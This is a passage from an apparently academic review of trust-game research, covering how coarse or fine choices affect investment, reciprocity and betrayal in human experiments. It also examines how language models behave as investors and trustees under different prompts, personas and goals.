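For the trustee, finer choices matter most when the game continues. Suppose the investor sends $10 every round until the trustee returns less than some amount y, and then stops for good. The trustee has no endowment. By returning y each round, the trustee keeps 30 − y for as long as the game lasts. By keeping everything, the trustee gets 30 once and nothing afterwards. With continuation probability δ, returning y pays at least as well when

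(30 − y)/(1 − δ) ≥ 30, or δ ≥ y/30

So the required continuation probability equals the share of the tripled money that the trustee has to return. The same rule holds in the $5 game, where the trustee returned $7.50 of the $15 and the threshold was 0.5.

A trustee that can return only half or nothing has to return $15 to keep the investor in the game, which is rational only if δ is at least 0.5. If the investor will keep investing for any profit, a trustee with finer choices can return less.

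| Trustee's steps | Smallest return that gives the investor a profit | δ needed | Trustee keeps per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half or nothing | $15 | 0.50 | $15 |
| Tenths of the tripled money | $12 | 0.40 | $18 |
| Whole dollars | $11 | 0.37 | $19 |
| Cents | $10.01 | 0.33 | $19.99 |

At δ = 0.4, a selfish half-or-nothing trustee would betray in the first round, while a selfish trustee with whole-dollar choices could return $11 every time. Finer choices make cooperation possible in shorter relationships, but they also let the trustee take almost all of the gain. The $10 investment creates a gain of $20 each round, and the investor gets only $1 of it when the trustee returns $11, compared with $5 if the trustee returned half.

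The investor can resist this by asking for more. If the investor insists on $15, the threshold is 0.5 for both kinds of trustee, so the finer choices make no difference. If the investor insists on $20, a fine-grained trustee will agree when δ is at least 2/3, but a half-or-nothing trustee can't return that amount, however long the game is likely to last.

Simulations by Rieskamp and Todd (2006), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Strategies for Asymmetric Social Interactions*, suggest that evolution may favor undemanding investors. In each of 100 runs, they gave 100 agents simple strategies for both roles and let the more successful strategies spread for 1,000 generations. Investments and returns came in steps of 10%. With δ at 0.99, a trustee would profit from returning almost any share, so equal splitting was easily sustainable. Yet in 81 runs the investors came to send nothing. In the other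 19, they sent everything and stopped for good after a return below about a third. The trustees in those runs returned 40%, the smallest step that gave the investor a profit. Investors finished each round with 12 and trustees with 28, including the trustee's own endowment of 10.

Rieskamp and Todd's payoff calculations help explain the lopsided result. They compared an investor who stops after any return below 34% with one who stops after any return below 67%. Against a trustee who always returns 67%, both earn the same. Against one who always returns 34%, the less demanding investor earns 10.20 a round and the stricter one 10.01, because the stricter one stops after the first round. The less demanding investor never earned less than the stricter one against the five trustee strategies they considered, but once investors accept 34%, trustees have no reason to return more.

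Another version gave each player two options, and the trustee's only positive return left the investor with 12. Cooperation emerged in 14 of 100 runs, not significantly different from the 19. So a coarse scale isn't in itself an obstacle to cooperation. The threshold depends on the smallest acceptable return the trustee can make, so it is lower when the choice is "12 or nothing" than when it is "half or nothing". The comparison is imperfect because players in this version also moved simultaneously.

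### Small investments as a test

In a repeated game, an investor with finer choices than the trustee can use a small investment to learn about the trustee. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) analyse a game in which the investor chooses no, low, medium or high trust, and the trustee can only return or default. In their baseline game, the investor gets 24 a round by choosing no trust. High trust gives the investor 56 if the trustee returns and 0 if the trustee defaults, while low trust gives 32 or 20. Compared with no trust, a default therefore leaves the investor 24 worse off at high trust but only 4 worse off at low trust. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.75.

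In the first case, the investor can only refuse or choose high trust, and stops trusting for good after a default. Never trusting is worth 24/(1 − 0.75) = 96 over the whole game. Trusting is worth 224 with a trustee who always returns and 72 with one who defaults at once. The investor breaks even when the chance μ of meeting the reliable trustee satisfies 224μ + 72(1 − μ) = 96, or μ ≈ 16%. In a single round, the break-even μ would be 24/56, or about 43%.

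Suppose the investor can also try low trust for one round and move to high trust if the trustee returns. This strategy is worth 200 with the reliable trustee and 92 with the other. It beats never trusting when μ is above about 4%, and it beats starting with high trust when μ is below about 45%. When μ is between 4% and 16%, only the investor with finer choices will trust, and both players gain from the extra options. When μ is between 16% and 45%, the investor with coarser choices starts with high trust, while the one with finer choices starts with low trust as a test. In the first round, a successful test produces 54 for the two players together, whereas high trust that the trustee honours produces 98.

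This calculation assumes that an unreliable trustee defaults at the first opportunity. In Kartal and colleagues' full analysis, a selfish trustee sometimes returns a small investment to receive a larger one, and then defaults. The main result still holds. An investor with more options can always copy what an all-or-nothing investor would do, so in equilibrium the investor can't be worse off. The players' combined payoff, however, may fall when reliable trustees are common enough. Because trustees have an incentive to fake reliability, an AI agent's return of a small first investment is weak evidence that it is reliable.

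### Putting the amounts on a common scale

The share of the endowment sent, x/E, can score the investor's choice in every design, but it's less obvious how to score returns. One option is to score a choice by its position on the permitted scale, as *Coopshift* does for the traveler's dilemma, where the number of possible claims varies from 8 to 64 and the score runs from 0 for the lowest claim to 1 for the highest. In a trust game, this method would give a score of 1 to a trustee who returns half when the only options are half or nothing, and 0.5 to a trustee with finer choices who returns the same amount.

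Schniter and colleagues use the investor's return on investment, (y − x)/x, where x is the amount sent and y is the amount returned. It equals −1 if the trustee keeps everything, 0 if the investor breaks even and 0.5 if the trustee returns half of a tripled investment. The break-even point is 0 whatever the multiplier, whereas the share of the multiplied money that the trustee must return for the investor to break even depends on the multiplier. The measure is undefined when the investor sends nothing, so those games need a separate count.

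Averaging returns over investments of different sizes can mislead. *Preferences of adolescents*, a dataset of experimental decisions, measures trustworthiness as the average share each participant says they would return across all possible investments. Suppose a trustee returns half of a full investment and nothing otherwise. This trustee scores 5% when averaged over ten equally spaced investments, but 50% in an all-or-nothing game. A fair comparison of the two designs should use only returns on full investments.

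For repeated games, Kartal and colleagues provide an index based on payoffs:

(observed payoff − payoff without trust) / (payoff under full cooperation − payoff without trust)

All three payoffs cover the same number of rounds. If full cooperation in the repeated investment game above means that the investor sends $10 and gets back $15, a pair that does this scores 1 for the investor, 1 for the trustee and 1 jointly. A pair that settles on a return of $11 also scores 1 jointly, but the investor scores 0.2 and the trustee 1.27. Publishing only the joint score would hide this shift in gains from the investor to the trustee.

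### Where betrayal begins on a fine scale

When the trustee can return only half or nothing and the multiplier is 3, betrayal is easy to identify, because only a return of zero leaves the investor worse off. On a fine scale, any return below x, the amount the investor sent, is a betrayal. Returning exactly x avoids betrayal but gives the investor nothing for taking the risk.

The borderline case, in which the trustee returns exactly what was invested, can be common. In the all-or-nothing game run by Schniter and colleagues, 37 trustees received $30 and could return any part of it. Nothing was returned by 19% of them, while 8% returned some money but less than $10, 24% returned exactly $10 and 49% returned more. The betrayal rate is therefore 27%, but it would be 51% if it included trustees who only gave the investment back. The paper describes 73% of the investments as having a return on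 investment greater than zero, which is consistent with the other percentages only if the 24% who broke even are included. Reporting losses, break-even returns and profits separately avoids this ambiguity. The average loss should also be reported with the betrayal rate, since returning $9 and returning $0 both count as betrayal.

Rounding can change which returns count as betrayals. Hula and colleagues rounded people's actual returns to the nearest of 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 of the money received, to keep their model simple enough to compute. Anyone counting betrayals from the rounded data would misclassify some returns, though Hula and colleagues weren't doing this. The table below shows the investor's profit or loss on a $10 investment before and after rounding to three different scales.

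| Actual return | Actual result | Rounded to half or nothing | Rounded to sixths | Rounded to quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | −$3 | −$10 | −$5 | −$2.50 |
| $8 | −$2 | +$5 | $0 | −$2.50 |
| $11 | +$1 | +$5 | $0 | −$2.50 |
| $13 | +$3 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Rounding to half or nothing turns the $8 betrayal into generous sharing, and rounding to sixths turns it into a break-even return. Rounding to quarters turns the $11 return into a betrayal. If the scale includes the break-even share, which is 1/K of the multiplied money, rounding can still hide betrayals but can't create them in this way.

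Agents may themselves round a graded choice to a binary one. Two of the trustee strategies that Rieskamp and Todd analyse treat an investment of at least 90% as trust and anything smaller as distrust. A trustee using either strategy would return nothing to the risk-averse investor who sends $7, though the game allows a more graded response.

Before comparing results from studies with different scales, it's worth checking the following:

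- **Options:** How many amounts could each player choose, and what was the largest? Could both players choose zero?
- **Amounts used:** Which amounts did the agents actually choose? An agent that only ever sends $0 or $10 is playing a coarse game even if the rules allow every dollar.
- **Matching investments:** Do the trustees' scores refer to investments of the same size?
- **Raw data:** Did anyone round the amounts before scoring them, and does the rounded scale include the break-even return?
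- **Betrayal:** Does the count include break-even returns, and how much did betrayed investors lose?
- **Continuation:** In repeated games, is δ above the threshold for the smallest acceptable return in each design?
- **Instructions:** Do the prompts differ in anything besides the options? In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, the trustee's prompt gives each player the goal of earning more, while the investor's prompt states no goal.

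## What limited choices do to trust and reciprocity

Limiting the options in a one-round trust game affects how people play, even though it would make no difference to purely selfish players. The clearest evidence comes from Schniter and colleagues, who changed what the investor could send but kept the trustee's options the same.

### All or nothing versus any amount

The experiment involved 248 people, mostly undergraduates, at Chapman University in California. Each played once with an anonymous partner. Investors started with $10, trustees started with nothing, and the experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent. In the coarse version, the investor could send only $0 or $10. In the fine version, the investor could send any amount from $0 to $10 in one-cent steps, which gave 1,001 options. Trustees in both versions could return any part of what they received.

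| | Any amount | All or nothing | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 76 | 48 | |
| Average investment | $5.50 (0.43) | $7.71 (0.61) | < 0.001 |
| Investors who sent nothing | 16% | 23% | 0.349 |
| Investors' average earnings | $10.35 (0.36) | $10.02 (0.73) | 0.217 |
| Trustees' average earnings | $10.65 (0.76) | $15.40 (1.42) | < 0.001 |
| Average return on a $10 investment | $12.71 | $10.03 | |
| Profit per dollar on a $10 investment | $0.27 (0.08) | $0.00 (0.09) | 0.053 |

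Investors sent 40% more on average when they could send only everything or nothing than when they could also choose amounts in between. About 58% sent $5 or more when intermediate amounts were allowed, so about the same share would have sent everything in the all-or-nothing version if investors had simply rounded to the nearer option. The actual share was 77%. Schniter and colleagues had expected an increase because people in dictator games tend to avoid the most selfish option, and in the all-or-nothing version an investor can avoid it only by sending everything.

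The extra investment raised each pair's combined earnings from $21.00 to $25.42, but the trustees kept all of the gain. In both versions, a full investment left the trustee with $30 and the investor with nothing, but trustees returned $2.68 less on average when the investor had faced an all-or-nothing choice. If they had returned $12.71 in that version too, investors would have earned about $12.09 on average instead of $10.02.

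### How strong the evidence is

The drop in returns is much less certain than the rise in investment. The p-value of 0.053 is one-sided, and the test statistic of 1.611 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.11. Only 21 investors sent the full $10 in the fine version, compared with 37 in the coarse one.

Schniter and colleagues also report that 95% of full investments in the fine version had a return on investment above zero, compared with 73% in the coarse version (one-sided p = 0.036). Both percentages include investments that only broke even. Without those, the shares are 71% and 49%, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.08.

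The later paper by Gómez-Miñambres and colleagues adds ten pairs to the fine version, bringing the total to 268 participants, and keeps the all-or-nothing data unchanged. The average investment in the fine version becomes $5.60, and the average return on a full investment becomes $13.00. The one-sided p-value falls to 0.024, or about 0.05 two-sided. The drop comes from only three more full investments, on which the trustees must have returned about $15 each. Adding participants after a borderline result can also make the evidence look stronger than it is.

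### Why unused options might matter

Schniter and colleagues think trustees judge investors partly by the options they turned down. An investor who sends $10 when $7 was possible has passed up a chance to keep some money safe. An investor who could send only $10 or nothing may have sent $10 just to avoid sending nothing.

Gómez-Miñambres and colleagues model this idea with two kinds of investor. Trusting investors feel guilty about sending less than everything, while cautious investors feel more uneasy the more they send. In the fine version, only trusting investors send $10, so a trustee who receives $10 knows the investor is trusting. In the coarse version, both kinds may send $10, so the trustee can't tell which kind sent it.

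In the model, a trustworthy trustee who receives 3x returns 3x − 1/β, where β measures the guilt of keeping money. This guilt is stronger towards a trusting investor (β_H) than towards a cautious one (β_L). A trustee who thinks the investor is trusting with probability θ has

β = θβ_H + (1 − θ)β_L

After a full investment, θ is 1 in the fine version. In the coarse version it equals p, the proportion of trusting people in the population. The trustee therefore feels less guilt in the coarse version and returns less.

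The model predicts the right direction but only a small effect. Cautious investors send less than $10 in the fine version and all $10 in the coarse one only if β_H and β_L are fairly close. With a $10 endowment and a multiplier of 3, this condition keeps the average difference in returns below 2.5(1 − p)(3p − 1) dollars, which is at most 83 cents. The measured difference in the larger sample is $2.97, but its standard error is about $1.20, so the data don't clearly rule out an effect as small as 83 cents.

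A second experiment by Gómez-Miñambres and colleagues tested whether people draw the inference the model requires. They described one version of the game to each of 189 new participants and paid them for accurately predicting how others would see it. The answers imply that an observer of a $10 investment in the fine version would be 97% sure that the investor was "completely trusting". In the coarse version, the observer would assign about 40% each to "completely trusting" and "mostly trusting", and 20% to "somewhat trusting". Participants also predicted lower returns on full investments in the coarse version ($12.72 against $14.44). Because the participants were observers, their answers show that the inference is natural, but not that it determined what real trustees returned.

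### Which theories fit

In theories of fairness based on outcomes alone, trustees care only about how much each player ends up with. After a $10 investment, the trustee has the same $30 and the same possible returns in both versions, so these theories predict that trustees will return the same amount in both. Comparing the two versions is therefore a good test of whether the investor's other options matter to trustees.

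Some theories about intentions also predict no difference. In the models of Rabin (1993) and of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), people repay kindness, which they measure against a benchmark between the most and the least that the other player could have given them. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), a paper on games in which players' beliefs affect their payoffs, includes an example that uses the midpoint as the benchmark. If a player gives 5 when the only alternative was to give 1, the benchmark is 3 and the kindness is 2.

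When an investor sends $10 and expects $12 back, the trustee keeps $18, but would have had nothing if the investor had refused. The benchmark is $9, so the kindness is also $9. Allowing the investor to send $7 changes neither the best nor the worst outcome for the trustee, so the kindness stays the same. Averaging all the possible investments wouldn't distinguish the two versions either, because the average is $5 in both. To explain a difference between them, a theory has to account for which kinds of investor would choose each amount.

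Other experiments cited in the two papers support the idea that intentions matter. Trustees return less when the experimenter forces the investor to invest. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, people reject an 80/20 split more often if the proposer could have offered an equal one.

But trustees might compare an investment with what they think investors usually send. Ten dollars is far above the average investment in the fine version ($5.50) and only a little above the average in the coarse one ($7.71). Schniter and colleagues tested this with fine-version investments above $7, which exceed that version's average by about as much as $10 exceeds the coarse average. These earned a median profit of 40 cents per dollar, compared with zero on full investments in the coarse version. They count this against the explanation, but the evidence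 is no stronger than the main result (p = 0.052, again one-sided). They also acknowledge that norms may differ between the versions, so that people expect an investor to send "everything" in one and "something" in the other.

### When trustees can't tell investors apart

All-or-nothing choices can make cautious and trusting investors look alike, and so can hiding the investment, as Gross and colleagues did. Their theoretical argument helps explain who gains when trustees can't tell investors apart. Players in their experiment had the same options throughout, however, so it didn't test the effect of limiting choices.

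If the trustee can see the investment, each investor has a reason to send more, because a larger amount makes the trustee more likely to share. Gross and colleagues call this the incentive effect. When trustees can respond only to the average they expect, investors who send less than that average benefit from the generosity of others, while those who send more get less credit than they would if the amount were visible. This is the distribution effect, which exists only if investors send different amounts, as they did in the experiment. When the amount was hidden, four of the 37 investors sent nothing, 24 sent part of their $10 and nine sent all of it.

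When the amount was visible, trustees almost never shared unless they had received the full $10. Gross and colleagues interpret this to mean that trustees see anything less than the maximum as distrust. But fairness may explain part of the pattern. If the investor sends x dollars and the trustee returns half of the tripled amount, the investor ends with 10 + 0.5x and the trustee with 1.5x, which are equal only when x = 10. After a $5 investment, sharing would leave the investor with $12.50 and the trustee with $7.50. Schniter and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing investments of the same size.

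### Building trust in small steps

Over repeated rounds, intermediate amounts also let an investor test the trustee. Kartal and colleagues had 684 students play either graded games, where investors could choose no, low, medium or high trust, or all-or-nothing games, where they could choose only no or high trust. The trustee's payoffs shrank by a third each round, in addition to the risk that the match would end. Future rounds were therefore worth less to trustees, so a selfish one would default as soon as the investor chose medium or high trust.

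One in eight trustees was a computer that always returned, and participants knew this. Kartal and colleagues compared four pairs of games that differed in how risky trust was. They measured risk as the share of human trustees who would have to be reliable for an all-or-nothing investor to break even. The table uses their payoff index, which is 0 when nobody trusts and 1 under full cooperation. It leaves out each session's first ten matches, when players were still learning.

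| Pair of games | Reliable trustees needed | Joint index: graded | Joint index: all or nothing | Trustee index: graded | Trustee index: all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.8% | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Larger losses after default | 15.0% | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Smaller gains for the investor | 23.8% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Smaller gains, plus three computers that always default | 41.7% | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

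The joint index differs significantly only in the top and bottom rows. In the baseline pair, players earned more together when the investor had fewer options. With the intermediate options available, 67% of investors began with low trust and only 9% with high trust. Low trust creates much less value even when the trustee reciprocates, so pairs gave up part of the possible gain while the investor tested the trustee. Without those options, about 65% of investors followed strategies that began with high trust. Joint earnings rose because enough trustees were reliable, but trustees again took most of the benefit, and investors' payoffs didn't improve significantly.

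Testing trustees with a little trust first helped when many of them were unreliable. In the all-or-nothing game in the bottom row, 61% of investors refused to trust in both of the first two rounds. In the graded version, 69% started with low trust, and trust then grew in some of those relationships.

One result points the opposite way from the 2015 experiment. Trustees who received high trust in the first round tended to return it more often in the all-or-nothing games than in the graded ones. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may signal that default is normal and that investors don't trust people to be honest, which could discourage honest behaviour. It may also lead players to think more strategically. The difference developed over many matches, so it could reflect trustees' earlier experience rather than how they interpreted the unused options. A one-round game that each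 trustee plays only once excludes that possibility.

### An experiment for AI agents

No published trust-game test appears to have varied only how finely AI agents can choose. Xie and colleagues come closest, since their language-model investors played both a game in which they chose how much to give and a yes-or-no game. But the yes-or-no game also had different payoffs, and its prompt included the probability that the trustee would cooperate. A difference in behaviour could come from any of these changes.

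Other studies vary something other than the choices available to players. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) uses 36 investment-game prompts with different budgets, and *Social Priors* (2026) varies the models' training and the description of the other player. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), the investor always chooses a whole-dollar amount. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) combines a yes-or-no investment decision with graded returns, but the players are people, some with AI support.

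A suitable experiment would need four versions of the trustee's prompt. Each version combines one sentence about the investor's options with one about the trustee's:

| | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's options | The investor could send either $0 or $10. | The investor could send any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10. |
| Trustee's options | You can return either $0 or $15. | You can return any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $30. |

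All four prompts then state that the investor sent $10 and that the trustee now has $30. The main comparison keeps the trustee's options fine and changes only the investor's. Different explanations of a model's behaviour predict different results:

| What determines the model's return | Effect of letting the investor send less |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff only | None: it returns $0 either way |
| Final payoffs for both players | None |
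| Kindness relative to a midpoint | None |
| Trust inferred from unused options | Higher returns, by almost $3 if it resembles people |
| A sense that testing makes default normal | Lower returns |

Comparing the two versions with a coarse trustee would show whether the effect persists when the trustee can't adjust the amount. If the people in the 2015 experiment had rounded their returns to the nearer of $0 and $15, everyone who returned $10 would have counted as sharing equally. The difference between the versions would then come only from trustees who returned less than $7.50. A benchmark with a half-or-nothing trustee could therefore miss much of the effect.

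The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* could serve as a starting point, but their examples would need to change. The investor's prompt explains the multiplier using a $10 investment out of $100, which an all-or-nothing rule would not allow. Examples that use only zero and the full amount work in every version of the game.

The fine prompt also mentions more possible amounts, which alone might affect a model's answer. A control could say that the investor would normally choose any whole-dollar amount, but that the experimenter had removed every option except $0 and $10 for this game. The same numbers then appear in the prompt, but the investor hasn't passed up a smaller investment. In another control, the experimenter would make the $10 transfer without giving the investor a choice. If the model returns just as much in that case, it probably isn't responding to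 the investor's intentions.

If a model's answers varied as much as people's, about 70 independent answers per version would give a 90% chance of detecting a $2.68 difference. Because the result might depend on the prompt's wording, it's better to write many paraphrases than to repeat one prompt 70 times, and to use each paraphrase in all four versions and compare the answers within it. Separate runs should ask which amounts the investor could have sent and how trusting the investor seems, because asking before the decision could draw the model's attention to the unused options.

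The investor role needs its own four prompts, with the same combinations of options. People sent more when they had to choose between sending everything and sending nothing, but a model may not. Running the two roles separately also ensures that every trustee prompt includes a full investment, even if the model rarely sends one as the investor.

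## Testing language models in a single round

People bring their own goals to a trust game played for money, but a language model has only the prompt and whatever tendencies it acquired in training, so small changes in wording can have large effects. In one experiment described below, a model invested nothing when prompted as a "profit-maximizing" assistant and nearly everything when prompted as a "helpful" one. Anyone comparing models therefore needs to know what prompt each was given.

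### Writing the prompt

The prompt first assigns the model a role and explains what happens to the money. Some models don't grasp the rules. Xie and colleagues counted how often each model sent an amount within the $10 it had, and the smallest Llama 2 model often didn't. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) quizzed each model on the rules and corrected wrong answers with worked examples. Quizzing catches misunderstandings, but the examples stay in the conversation and may suggest amounts to send.

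Ambiguous instructions are hard to spot because when a model misreads them, the result can look like distrust in the data. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) closely followed the instructions given to people in a 1995 experiment, which describe a random match with a stranger, but then announced ten rounds with the same partner. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes concluded that it probably had a new partner each round.

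The partner's description matters too. Li and colleagues called the partner "another person", so their results concern trust in people. Xie and colleagues described the partner as either a human or an AI agent, and most models sent more to the human. Vicuna-33b, for example, sent $0.40 more than usual to a human and $0.84 less to an AI agent.

The goal given in the prompt also affects what the game measures. Tewolde and colleagues tell every model to maximise its own total points, while Ou and colleagues' basic prompt gives no goal. Without one, the model has to infer what the game is for, and the result measures its default behaviour. With a selfish goal, the only correct choice for a trustee in a single round is to return nothing. A trustee that shares anyway has misread the payoffs or ignored the instruction, so this version tests comprehension and obedience more than trustworthiness.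 An investor with the same goal still has to predict what the trustee will do.

Many models have been trained on text about trust games, so Tewolde and colleagues leave out the game's name and call the actions A0 and A1. These neutral labels can introduce another bias if a model tends to pick the first or second option. In their printed prompt for the trust game, A0 is the cooperative action for both players, so a tendency to choose A1 would look like distrust in an investor and betrayal in a trustee. That tendency probably doesn't explain their results, because A0 is the least cooperative action in their traveler's dilemma and recent models chose it there. A designer can rule out this explanation by swapping the labels in half the runs.

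The model can then give either a choice or a probability for each action. Tewolde and colleagues ask for percentages and draw the action themselves, because models are poor at randomising in the proportions they intend. An answer of 50% means that the model would invest half the time, not that it puts the trustee's chance of sharing at 50%. A risk-neutral investor would answer 0% if it believed that chance was below the break-even point and 100% if it believed it was above. Researchers can ask for this belief in a separate run.

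Under the strategy method, a model playing the trustee states how much it would return for each possible investment, as a person would. A model that lists all its returns in one reply may apply the same percentage to each. Asking about each investment in a new conversation avoids this, and a large difference between the two sets of answers would show that the format affects them.

Finally, the experimenter needs many independent answers. Ou and colleagues collected 600 to 700 single-round games for each model and persona, but these came from only about 20 to 23 requests, each of which had the model play against itself 30 times. Games within a request may resemble one another, so it is safer to calculate standard errors by treating each request as one observation. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 doesn't provide independent answers either, because the model gives nearly the same answer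 every time. This is another reason to use paraphrases.

### Removing the return, then the other person

Two controls from human experiments help show why a model invests. In a dictator game, the recipient cannot return any money, and a lottery with the same odds replaces the other person's decision with chance. If the model takes the risk more often with a person than in the lottery, something about dealing with people must affect its choice besides the odds of winning.

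Xie and colleagues used both controls in the first large test of language models in trust games. The models they tested included GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The table compares GPT-4's results with those of the human experiments they cite, including Cox's dictator-game control.

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent in the trust game | $6.0 | $6.9 |
| Sent in the dictator game | $3.6 | $6.3 |
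| Difference | $2.4 | $0.6 |
| Relied on a person with a 46% chance of cooperating | 54% | 72% |
| Took a gamble with a 46% chance of winning | 29% | 21% |
| Difference | 25 points | 51 points |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do, but the dictator game results suggest a weaker conclusion. When nothing could come back, GPT-4 sent 91% as much as in the trust game, compared with 60% for people. The difference between GPT-4's amounts in the two games is only just significant (p = 0.05, one-sided). Most of what looks like trust in GPT-4 was probably generosity, or a wish to see the money tripled. Llama2-13b showed no sign of expecting a return.

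The lottery result suggests the opposite, since GPT-4 favoured relying on a person even more strongly than people did. It cited belief in "the power of trust" as a reason in one version and "calculated risks" in the other. The model may have responded to the language of trust and gambling as well as to the presence of another player. Describing both options in the same neutral words would test this.

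Another check is to vary the probability that the other player cooperates. Using Bohnet and Zeckhauser's payoffs, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and text-davinci-003 were more likely to trust as this probability rose. Vicuna-13b showed no such pattern, so its choices are weak evidence of how it judges risk.

### What personas add

To imitate a varied group of people, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. One persona with a strong belief in human goodness sent all $10, while an analyst sent $5. The personas produce a range of answers, but the average depends partly on which characters GPT-4 invented.

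Between November 2023 and January 2024, Ou and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard through the companies' public websites, without assigning them characters. The investor had 12 points and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. All three models sent about half on average, as did the 82 women in the human experiment they used for comparison. GPT-4 had invested a median of 70% of its endowment when given the 53 personas.

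As trustees, the models returned between 23% and 32% of the points they held, while the women returned an average of 17%. Because the trustee also started with 12 points, the investor breaks even if the trustee returns 17% after an investment of 4, 22% after 8 and 25% after 12. The women's average return was therefore just enough to repay the smallest investment. Their choices also varied about twice as much as any one model's, so a model can match the human average without reproducing the mix of trusting and distrustful people.

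A short instruction to play selfishly or unselfishly changed these results sharply. Claude sent 20% as a selfish investor and 87% as an unselfish one, and ChatGPT-4 sent 23% and 73%. Bard varied less, sending 49% and 66%. Selfish trustees returned 0% (Claude), 7% (ChatGPT-4) and 17% (Bard). Across all the games, changing the persona shifted play about 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model.

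### Thirty-six ways to ask

*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* used 36 investment prompts, with budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. Both partners were the same model. The table shows the average share invested when the models received each prompt in a new conversation, with no system prompt and at temperature 0.

| Budget | GPT-4o (August 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) |
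|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 79% | 58% | 75% |
| $1,000 | 79% | 42% | 65% |
| $100,000 | 71% | 33% | 75% |

Gemini became much more cautious as the stakes rose, while the other two changed less. A test with only the usual $10 would not have shown this difference. Most answers were zero, the full amount or a simple fraction such as a half or a fifth. The prompts cover a range of games like the one Xie and colleagues used, but the published scores are averages across these games, so they can't show how much of the investment was generosity.

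The experiment also included two methods meant to build trust beforehand, a friendly three-turn conversation and a system prompt describing an existing relationship. These methods raised Gemini's investments most and had little effect on GPT-4o's. When the stakes were high, they made DeepSeek invest less. Telling a model only that its partner was another AI had little effect.

### Near-universal refusal

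Results were very different by 2026, when Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. In the single-round version with no added rules, the recent models nearly always chose the uncooperative action in all four of the benchmark's dilemmas, including the trust game. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in all but one of the games.

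In the trust game, each player gets 4 points if neither cooperates and 10 if both do. The appendix gives these averages:

| Model | Average points in the trust game |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 5.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.06 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.22 |
| GPT-4o | 4.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 4.17 |
| All six | 4.56 |

These scores are a poor measure of how each model played, because a model's points depend heavily on its partners. For example, a trustee that keeps everything earns 20 points when it meets a trusting investor. Claude and GPT-4o earned the same amount, although one almost never cooperated and the other often did.

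The overall average is more informative. The two players share 20 points if the investor entrusts the money and 8 if not, whatever the trustee does. If investors entrust it in a fraction q of games, the average player therefore gets

4 + 6q

Setting this equal to 4.56 gives q ≈ 9%. Every model met every model in both roles three times, which makes 108 games, so investors entrusted the money in about ten of them. If GPT-4o trusted in half of its 18 games as investor, it accounts for nearly all the trust in the experiment. This calculation doesn't show how often trustees shared, because sharing only moves points between the players.

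Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population of users who gradually switched to whichever model earned more. More cooperative models such as GPT-4o died out, and average payoffs fell further.

### Is it the goal or the model?

The simplest explanation for the change is that the 2026 prompt told models to maximise their own points, while many earlier prompts didn't. The best way to test this is to keep the model and the game fixed and change only the goal in the prompt.

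Li and colleagues did that in early 2025. Their prompt began by calling the investor a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant. The investor then played ten rounds with a program that returned a fixed share of the tripled money, either 0%, 50% or 100%. They report each model's earnings as a share of the most it could have earned. We can convert the scores against the 50% program into average amounts sent, because an investor that sends x dollars ends the round with 10 + 0.5x dollars, up to a maximum of $15. The scores are rounded, so these amounts are accurate to within about 15 cents.

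| Investor | Profit-maximizing | Helpful | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $4.90 | $4.90 | $6.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $4.90 | $5.50 | $8.50 |
| o1-mini | about $0 | $6.70 | $9.40 |
| o3-mini | about $0 | $9.40 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $7.00 | $9.10 | $9.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | $7.30 | $8.80 | $9.70 |

One word made the difference between almost no trust and a great deal of it for OpenAI's two reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini. The effect wasn't always sensible, since the risk-seeking o3-mini sent its full $10 in every round even to the program that never returned anything. DeepSeek-R1 cut its average to about $4.30 with that program.

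But the model mattered too. Given the same profit-maximizing goal, DeepSeek-R1 sent $7 and o3-mini almost nothing. Switching the goal from "profit-maximizing" to "helpful" added about $3.40 on average across all six models. The most trusting model sent about $3.30 more than the least trusting, averaged over the three goals. By this rough measure, the goal and the model had about equal influence, whereas Ou and colleagues found a much larger effect for personas.

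*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides more evidence that the model matters. It compares reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same companies, using 100 trials per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 95 times and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only 16. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times without reasoning and 3 times with it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 96 times with extended thinking, and DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning, cooperated only 3 times. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain selfish play. These weren't trust games, however, and a player can defect in a prisoner's dilemma without distrusting anyone.

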